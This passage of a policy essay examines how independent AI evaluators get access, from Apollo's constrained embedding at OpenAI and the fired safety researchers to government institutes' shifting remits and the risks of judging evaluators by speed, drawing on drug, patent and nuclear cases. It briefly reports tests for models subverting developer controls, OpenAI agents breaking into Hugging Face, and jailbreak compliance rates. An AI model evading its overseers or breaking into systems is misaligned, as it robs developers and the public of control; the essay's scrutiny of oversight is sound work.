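Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI will supply relevant code, training data, test results and unfinished versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. A serious problem with biological safeguards, for example, would fall outside those claims even if Apollo came across it.

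OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an engineer who isn't on the list writes to an Apollo researcher, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to warn Apollo privately would therefore have to let OpenAI know.

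Apollo also faces limits on publishing what approved staff tell it. Suppose an engineer says that a team dropped a test because the model kept failing it. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent evidence, such as the test records, or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines and Apollo has no other evidence, Apollo may not report what the engineer said. It may report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

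The rule is reasonable in that employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the facts. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI some reason to attest. If readers assumed the worst whenever OpenAI declined, it would be better off confirming anything less damaging than what they assumed. But a company can also decline for innocent reasons, such as protecting a trade secret, so readers can't safely assume the worst, and would know only that something was missing, not whether it mattered.

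OpenAI may similarly ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can judge them. SecureBio's practice under AEF-1 is close to this. But a fact can be both confidential and unfavourable, as the details of a training run that went wrong probably would be, and an honest company might find it hard to say which reason prompted the redaction.

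Apollo can also discuss the terms publicly, which it considers essential to the agreement. This is an improvement on Epoch's FrontierMath agreement with OpenAI, which for a time kept Epoch from announcing who had funded the problems.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

It did not, judging by Altman's words. Employees don't normally need approval before talking to a colleague about their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks these conversations matter because staff can tell evaluators what they are missing. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily accepted credible evaluators who were doing valuable work, but concluded that the agreements don't meet the September pledge.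 He noticed that OpenAI described them as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

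The agreements still provide far more than SecureBio got. Apollo has four months, and it can see training data that an evaluator testing a finished model through an ordinary connection never sees. Large companies keep many of their own employees out of sensitive projects, so "employee-like" could never have meant access to everything. But a large part of what an employee has is the freedom to notice something unexpected and ask a colleague about it, and the list of approved contacts restricts that freedom.

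### The dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni says he worked on it too. The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said the company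 accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had set out in their open letter. The company denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company had already said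 the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published what it found, and the researchers say they can't answer an accusation that nobody has spelled out. They also worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it hasn't, and in November it signed a new agreement with METR.

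The lack of detail probably affects evaluators more than the dismissals themselves. If OpenAI had explained which disclosure broke which rule, other staff could avoid doing the same and talk freely about everything else. Without that explanation, their safest course is to say little. A list of approved contacts may help a bit, since anyone on it knows that the company has authorised the conversation. But Korbak's role had also authorised him to talk to METR, so approved contacts still risk saying the wrong thing.

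### Developers' reasons for setting limits

Developers have their own case for controlling access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), through which leading developers work together on safety, describes outside assessment as an addition to a company's internal work. The company's own teams first measure what a model can do and then assess its safeguards. Outsiders may confirm the results, use independent methods and supply missing expertise "where appropriate", as long as the work is secure and suits its purpose. This wording leaves developers with a lot of discretion, because in practice they decide when outside assessment is appropriate.

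OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that the outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, this testing covered risks including deception, cyber attacks and the planning of laboratory work.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. These are real concerns. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of theft, and a model without its biological filters is dangerous if the wrong people can use it. Internal messages contain private information about staff and customers alongside safety discussions. METR has also examined systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its staff could read everything at both companies,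 they would know the plans of two competitors.

Security and confidentiality are good reasons for a developer to vet evaluators, make them work on company equipment, and remove technical details from public reports. They also justify some restriction on reading internal messages, though the developer could let evaluators search the channels relevant to their work.

Confidentiality concerns explain much less about the rule that Apollo must tell OpenAI when unapproved staff contact it. An engineer who contacts Apollo already knows the secret, and Apollo can't publish it without an attestation or independent evidence. Telling OpenAI might stop the engineer from revealing something unrelated to the assessment, which is a fair concern, but it also discourages contact from the staff with the most uncomfortable things to say.

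Security also doesn't explain why SecureBio had four days with Astra instead of 20. A longer test adds some risk, but SecureBio's staff already had the model. A release date is a more likely reason for the short test.

Legislation could take some of these choices away from developers. The EU's code of practice already says that developers of models posing systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) notes. Kokotajlo wants governments to go further by requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be.

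## What decides what a government institute tests?

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but politicians control their budgets and choose their missions and directors. The British and American institutes both opened with "safety" in their names, and both dropped the word under new governments in 2025, within four months of each other. Politicians have a legitimate say in what an institute tests, because someone accountable to voters has to decide which dangers deserve public money. It is a problem if they also influence what the institute finds or which findings the public sees, and this is hard for outsiders to detect.

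### The UK institute gives up bias

The British institute's first published plans, from late 2023, listed four areas to evaluate: capabilities that could help people do harm, effects on society (including biased outputs and discrimination), the security of AI systems, and loss of human control.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025. He wrote to a parliamentary committee that it better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

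Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The record partly supports them. The institute's main test results of 2024 covered chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, autonomous tasks and ways around safeguards in five unnamed models. Bias seems to have been a small part of its published testing, so the government mostly cancelled work that the institute had planned but barely begun. The cancellation is still a loss to people such as job applicants whom a biased model wrongly rejects, because few other bodies have the institute's access to models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

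Ministers continued to include risks from the models themselves, which a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded. In a statement on 24 February, the government said that risks might come from the models as well as from people who misuse them, and it promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory also drew criticism. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, saw it as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. On the day of the renaming, the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services, according to the technology department (DSIT, 2025). This made the department a possible customer of a company whose models its institute tested.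 There is no evidence that the agreement made any test more lenient, but it would make a damning report on Claude more awkward for ministers.

### The US institute turns towards China

The American institute's early work resembled the British one's, partly because they did some of it together. In late 2024 the two published results from joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyber attacks and software development.

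On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a "pro-innovation, pro-science" replacement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now CAISSI). Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk. But he also wanted the centre to keep commercial AI secure to national standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, called this language somewhat contradictory.

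Lutnick told the centre to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The running example of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon fits this description, as it fitted the old agenda. The word "demonstrable" matters more for newer dangers, because someone usually has to look for a danger before anyone can demonstrate it. In June 2025 the evidence that models might evade their developers' controls came mostly from laboratory experiments. Thirteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The centre may study loss of control, because the listed risks are only examples, but its remit doesn't name that risk.

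The remit does name adversaries' AI systems. The centre looks for backdoors and foreign influence in these systems, and tracks how many people use them and the state of international competition. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's pages also include more recent assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

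It is less clear that bias left the American agenda. NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations in 2026, but one of its six groups still works on bias in generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, test models before agencies use them. The GSA was drafting a contract clause that would let the government assess models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, it was unclear whether the joint tests would look for the "woke" bias that President Trump wants to keep out of government. Testing for that would be quite different from testing for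 discrimination against job applicants.

### Whose permission does a public evaluator need?

Ease of access, as well as politics, probably explains why the centre publishes so much about Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The centre can test them without permission and publish a harsh report without losing future access. It can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees.

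Such agreements can give a government extensive access. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, few of which are public. But the developer still sets the terms, so the centre has some of the same reasons as SecureBio to accept a short test.

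A government has bargaining power that a nonprofit lacks, because it knows classified details about weapons, buys AI, and could regulate developers later. That power also makes its access to models depend on politics, since a developer has reason to share less if it fears officials will use a bad result to delay its launch.

The European Union can rely less on goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can test a model when documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so OpenAI couldn't decide alone that four days was enough. A developer that refuses access risks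 a fine with the same ceiling as the fine for breaking the rules.

The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so the AI Office's powers are weakest before release, when stopping a dangerous model is easiest. Models placed on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office needs specialists to use the access it demands, and it answers to the Commission, which also promotes investment in AI. Compulsory access makes an evaluator less dependent on the developer, but politicians who want to avoid a fight can still choose not to use these powers.

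### Several roles in one small centre

The American centre has several jobs besides testing, set out by NIST. Each could help or distort the testing.

| Role | How it could help testing | How it could distort testing |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to write voluntary standards and guidance | Testers know which methods fail | The centre may recommend what it can afford to run |
| Main government contact for the AI industry | Developers know whom to call, and may share more | The centre hears mostly from the companies it tests |
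| Assessing Chinese models and international competition | The same tests allow a fair comparison | Bad results for American models spoil the message |
| Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | Very little | Evidence of danger would help the other side |

The case for combining the roles is strongest for the first two. The centre's small budget wouldn't pay for several specialist bodies, and the centre can draw on its testing experience in its draft guidance on measuring uplift. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February, which gives outsiders a chance to object if the methods suit the centre too well. OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve the centre's power. That may mean that developers find the centre useful, that they prefer it to a tougher overseer, or quite possibly both.

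Opposing foreign regulation is the hardest role to defend, because it adds almost nothing to testing. If the centre found that an American model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon while its own officials were telling Europeans that strict rules for such models are unnecessary, publishing the result would weaken their argument. The same result for a Chinese model would not. The role also gives the centre a mixed mission, like that of the old nuclear regulators that promoted their industry. The Commerce Department could move the role to one of its trade offices without losing any expertise in testing.

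Nobody has shown that the centre changed a finding for commercial reasons. The DeepSeek comparison may well have been accurate, and testing American models with the same methods was good practice. But readers can't judge whether the centre is even-handed if they see the unfavourable reports on Chinese models and few reports on the American models that most of them use.

### What became of the Scale AI agreement?

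In February 2025, a few months before it was renamed, the American institute picked Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to run tests on its behalf. The two would design the tests together, and developers of any size could have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with the government. This could save the institute, a small public body, much of the work.

The first benchmark from the partnership, the DualChem chemistry questions, came out about 20 months later. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they had identified possible harmful uses. Scale declined to discuss other work with the centre, so it is unclear whether developers ever used the testing service.

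Max Fenkell, who runs policy at Scale, said the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. But choosing the questions also shapes the results, and Scale has ties to the companies whose models it tests. It has sold training data to developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company. There is no evidence that Meta has seen the private questions, but the arrangement still needs a clear public rule about who may see them. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath caused concern for the same reason.

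### The White House steps in

The American centre's written remit has changed little since June 2025, but control over it has changed a great deal. In April 2026, the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

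On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to design the process. The test that decides which models the process covers is classified, and the NSA's director makes the final decision (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). Soon afterwards, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to reporters. The centre kept testing models for the government's own use.

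The halt seems to have been incomplete. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, after the reported instruction, yet NIST's site lists the centre's assessment of it. The centre also published its draft on uplift in November, two weeks after AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing research. The administration may have relaxed the rule or applied it only to some kinds of work. If it still withheld reports on American models while allowing reports on Chinese ones, readers would get a badly distorted picture even if every report were accurate.

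CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which is plausible for a body this small. The move would also put the people who know the test results closer to those who might want to hide them.

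Some secrecy is reasonable. Hickok accepts that publishing the cyber tests would show attackers which methods the government can detect. But the government could publish the general rules without the test questions. It finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but hasn't released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Hickok adds that the executive order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress.

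### Could Congress protect an evaluator from the president?

The United States has traditionally protected regulators by putting them under several commissioners whom the president can dismiss only for a good reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission works this way on paper. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, and she sued because he hadn't given any of the reasons the law allowed, "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

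On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter. It held that the limit on the president's power to remove her was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters.

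The ruling changes little for CAISSI, whose directors never had this protection, but it makes the obvious reform much harder. The law protecting nuclear commissioners uses nearly the same words as the one the Court struck down, so it probably wouldn't survive a challenge. Protection for members of a new AI commission with power to block releases or fine developers would face the same problem.

An evaluator that only tests models and reports the results is a less certain case. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts accepted that not every office created by Congress carries executive power, but that his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* (2026) quotes him as writing that Congress may also set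 up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress already has one such body, the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't dismiss alone. A similar office could test AI models and publish what it found.

That office would be independent of the president but would lack power over developers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let officials appointed by Congress investigate and inform but not enforce the law, so the office could warn the public about a dangerous model but couldn't stop its release. It would also depend on Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting off its funding.

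Congress could also write protections into the centre's duties, such as a requirement to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days, with a narrow exception for dangerous details. The president could still dismiss the director, but the successor would have the same legal duty. Such a law would help most if someone outside the government could sue when the centre failed to publish a summary.

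Britain has no equivalent constitutional obstacle. In 2011 Parliament gave the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes forecasts of the government's finances, a legal duty to work independently of ministers. The AI Security Institute has no such law, so a minister could drop another risk from its agenda by announcement, as Kyle dropped bias.

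## What happens when evaluators are judged by speed or by numbers of certificates?

Politicians who fund an evaluator can't easily tell whether its findings are right, because a missed danger may stay hidden for years, but they can count its finished reports and the days each one took. The obvious way to judge it is therefore by throughput, the number of evaluations or certificates completed in a given time. Donors and customers may use the same measure. Economic theory suggests that judging evaluators this way could make them careless. There is evidence on the question from drug approvals, patents and nuclear licensing, but its quality is uneven.

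### Paying for the task that outsiders can count

The standard economic account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In its model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The worker gets a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. Both tasks are equally tiring, and the worker is happy to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and divides the hours as the employer asks. With even a small bonus, the worker spends every hour on the measured task because it pays better. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best by offering no bonus.

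Outsiders can count the tests an evaluator finishes, but they mostly can't see whether it follows up odd results. In the biological weapons example, following up might mean repeating a session in which the model gave a novice surprisingly good advice. If the evaluator skips the repeat, it has an extra day for the next model, and probably nobody notices.

Extra work on one task usually displaces only some of the work on the other. For this case, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the employer can measure the countable task without error, the best bonus is B₁ − B₂ × k. Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of countable work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the other work, and k is how much of the other work each extra countable unit displaces.

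Suppose, with invented figures, that one more finished test is worth £10,000 to the public and a day of follow-up is worth £30,000. If each extra test displaces half a day of follow-up, the formula gives a best bonus of £10,000 − £15,000, which is negative, so any bonus for finishing tests does harm. If each extra test displaces only a tenth of a day, the best bonus is £7,000. If the two tasks help each other, the best bonus is more than £10,000.

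The model also explains why homeowners rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily monitor how much care a builder takes, and a reward for speed would encourage the builder to take less care. Commercial buyers often offer such rewards, because their projects are more standardised and they can specify and check the quality. By the same reasoning, a deadline for an AI evaluator is safer when someone else can check the quality of its work.

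Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory doesn't imply that every evaluator should have a fixed budget and no targets. It assumes that people on a flat wage will still do a fair amount of work and divide their time as asked, which is more likely of a motivated scientist than of an evaluator that wants to please a developer. They also find that an employer should group tasks by how easy they are to measure, and give stronger incentives to whoever does the measurable ones. An institute could judge one team on how quickly it runs standard question sets, and give another a fixed budget to investigate anything that looks strange.

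### Ten long tests or forty short ones?

Testing more systems quickly can sometimes be better than testing fewer thoroughly. In an invented example, an evaluator has 200 working days and 40 AI systems to examine, four of which are dangerous. It never mistakes a safe system for a dangerous one, but it misses a dangerous system with probability e^(−d/20) after *d* days of testing. A 20-day test therefore misses 37% of dangerous systems and a 5-day test misses 78%. If the evaluator tests ten randomly chosen systems for 20 days each, it finds 0.63 dangerous systems on average. If it tests all forty for five days each, it finds 0.88.

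| Average result | Ten 20-day tests | Forty 5-day tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that wrongly pass | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| Systems still waiting for a test | 30 | 0 |
| Dangerous releases if no system ships without a pass | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| Dangerous releases if every system ships unless the evaluator finds a danger | 3.4 | 3.1 |

If systems need a pass to ship, the long tests are far safer, but 30 systems have to wait. If every system ships unless the evaluator finds a danger, the 30 untested systems also ship, and on average three of them are dangerous. The short tests then do slightly better, because testing every system briefly catches more dangerous ones than testing a quarter of them thoroughly. So whether an emphasis on throughput does harm depends on whether systems need a pass to ship.

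Simple performance measures would favour the short tests in both cases. An evaluator that chose them would finish four times as many evaluations and find more dangers, 0.88 on average against 0.63, because it would look at more systems. A government that required a pass before release and rewarded its evaluator for each danger found could therefore reward the approach that wrongly clears eight times as many dangerous systems.

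In the US and the UK, AI models can ship without an outside evaluator's approval, so the example gives some support for testing every model briefly. But the advantage of short tests is small, and modest changes to the assumptions reverse it:

- If the first three days of each test go on setting up, the short tests lead to 3.6 dangerous releases and the long ones to 3.4.
- If the evaluator can guess which systems are riskiest, and half of the dangerous ones are among the ten it tests for longer, the long tests lead to about 2.7.
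- If people use untested systems more warily, and this cuts the harm from a dangerous one by 9%, the long tests do less harm overall. Most of the dangerous systems released under the long tests are openly untested, whereas under the short tests every one of them carries a pass.

I would put most weight on the wariness assumption.

Customers may be reassured by any outside test, in which case a pass serves as permission even where the law doesn't require it. Evaluators also can't always choose a longer test, because developers often set the testing window.

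### Drug reviews against the clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Until 1992 it had no deadline for deciding, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed a law under which drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the agency aims to decide on nine in ten drugs by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement and 12 months for the rest. After 1997, the 12-month deadline fell to ten months. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

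In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in a medical journal that drugs the FDA approved shortly before deadlines set by Congress were more likely to have safety problems later. KFF Health News summarised the finding in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. FDA officials disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) then examined the question over a longer period.

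One study first examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Among urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the chance of approval had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such peak in month six. The drop after the deadline makes sense because a late drug no longer counted towards the annual target, so the agency had less reason to hurry.

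The researchers then followed 337 drugs from the deadline era, comparing those that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, the year and the company's experience. The odds that a drug later received a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label, were 3.3 times as high for the pre-deadline group. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, for example, about 12% of the pre-deadline group would be.

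Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which would produce a similar pattern without any rushing. That explanation isn't entirely convincing, since the comparison group also included drugs that missed the deadline, and these may have been even more difficult. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens late in the review, when staff should be working out warnings and plans for managing risks.

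*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, rejects the finding that deadlines made approved drugs less safe, arguing that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had objected in 2008, so he had an interest in defending the agency, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a few misclassified drugs can change the estimate a lot. There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when drugs were approved, but the evidence that they made those drugs less safe is disputed.

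Other evidence suggests that rushing can do harm even without official deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Across the US, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than twice the share an even spread would give. The drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

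Quotas and financial years don't explain these surges, so the regulators may have been trying to meet their own informal targets. Abolishing an official deadline might therefore not stop the rushing. Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly, or holding back some drugs from busy periods for a second review. An AI institute could similarly repeat a few of the tests it finished just before a release date or the end of its financial year.

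### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examination offers a cleaner test of the effect of having less time, because the same examiners handle similar applications under different time limits. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the hours allowed by roughly 10% to 15%, and examiners at the top grade get about half as much time as those at the bottom.

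Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual patent examiners through promotions that reduced their time allowance. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Because the study followed the same people, the office promoting lenient examiners can't explain the result. Promotion may also bring more experience or less supervision, but experience builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops at each promotion.

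IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, in a dataset of 1.4 million patent applications, senior (GS-14) examiners had a grant rate 29% higher than junior (GS-7) examiners. The researchers estimated that doubling examination times would reduce the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This is an extrapolation, since the patent office has not doubled its examination times.

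Patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't find a reason to reject it in time has to grant it. Running out of time therefore favours the applicant. It would also favour an AI developer if the evaluator had the burden of proof.

Fees may add to the pressure. Frakes and Wasserman argue that the patent office's fee schedule gives it a financial reason to grant patents when its income falls short of its costs. They propose restructuring the fees, limiting repeat applications and giving examiners more time. An AI evaluator that earned more from a pass than from a failure would have a similar problem, even if nobody set it a target.

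### Reactor licences in 18 months

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's milestone schedules used to be nonbinding. In May 2025, President Trump's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* directed it to adopt fixed deadlines, including at most 18 months for a final decision on whether a company may build and operate a new reactor. The commission charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees it can recover. A late review therefore costs the commission money, much as late drug reviews threatened the FDA's budget.

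*Executive Order 14300* (2025) gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission one year to decide whether an existing reactor can keep running, and tells it to cut staff. The commission's task is harder than the FDA's, whose deadlines came with money for more reviewers. The order also cuts the advisory committee that reviews reactor safety to the legal minimum, according to *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. Axios' *Trump nuclear orders aim to greatly speed reactor construction* (2025) questioned how quickly an understaffed commission could make licensing decisions.

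American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that the commission marked the order's first anniversary by listing its achievements. It had issued a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium plant and renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in less than 12 months. It had also finished five rules and proposed seven more, out of 27 planned. These achievements show that the commission is working faster, but they are very little evidence of whether its decisions are sound.

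There is no evidence yet that the reactor deadlines have reduced safety, and there could hardly be any, since new reactors take years to build and accidents are rare. The expectation of harm comes from theory and from the studies of drugs and patents. The commission can still meet a deadline by refusing an application, but its members may hesitate to refuse under a president who wants more reactors and who dismissed one of their colleagues three weeks after signing the order.

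### What delay costs

A slow regulator can also do harm, which is a strong argument for deadlines. KFF Health News reported that the average FDA review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. If a hypothetical drug would save 1,000 lives a year, getting it to patients 14 months sooner would save about 1,170 people. The patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to identify than those it injures, so a regulator that wants to avoid blame may review for too long. A deadline pushes against that tendency.

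The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, adds that strict review can discourage companies from developing drugs at all. It is unclear how much the deadlines sped up review, because the fees also paid for extra staff. The drug centre's workforce grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though some of that growth came before the fees. Carpenter and colleagues accept that, despite the safety problems they found, deadlines could bring a net benefit if patients gain enough from earlier decisions.

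The White House makes a similar case for reactors. According to *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The White House blames the regulator for being too averse to risk. The accident at Three Mile Island and high construction costs are also plausible reasons, and faster licensing would do little to reduce those costs.

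In the invented example of 40 AI systems, if no system can ship without a pass, short tests lead to the release of 27 more safe systems than long tests, and 2.7 more dangerous ones. Short tests are therefore better only if the harm from one dangerous release is smaller than the benefit of releasing about ten safe systems sooner. That could easily be true for a tool that might give bad tax advice, but it is very hard to believe for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

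AI evaluators need deadlines, because a report that arrives after a release can't inform the decision to release. But a government could design the deadline to reduce the harm from haste. The clock could start only once the developer has provided full access, which would give the developer a reason to provide it quickly. If time ran out, the evaluator could publish an "incomplete" finding and list the tests it hadn't finished, so that nobody would mistake an unfinished evaluation for a pass. The evaluator also shouldn't lose funding for needing more time, as the FDA could under its deadlines.

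### Counting AI evaluations, filings and certificates

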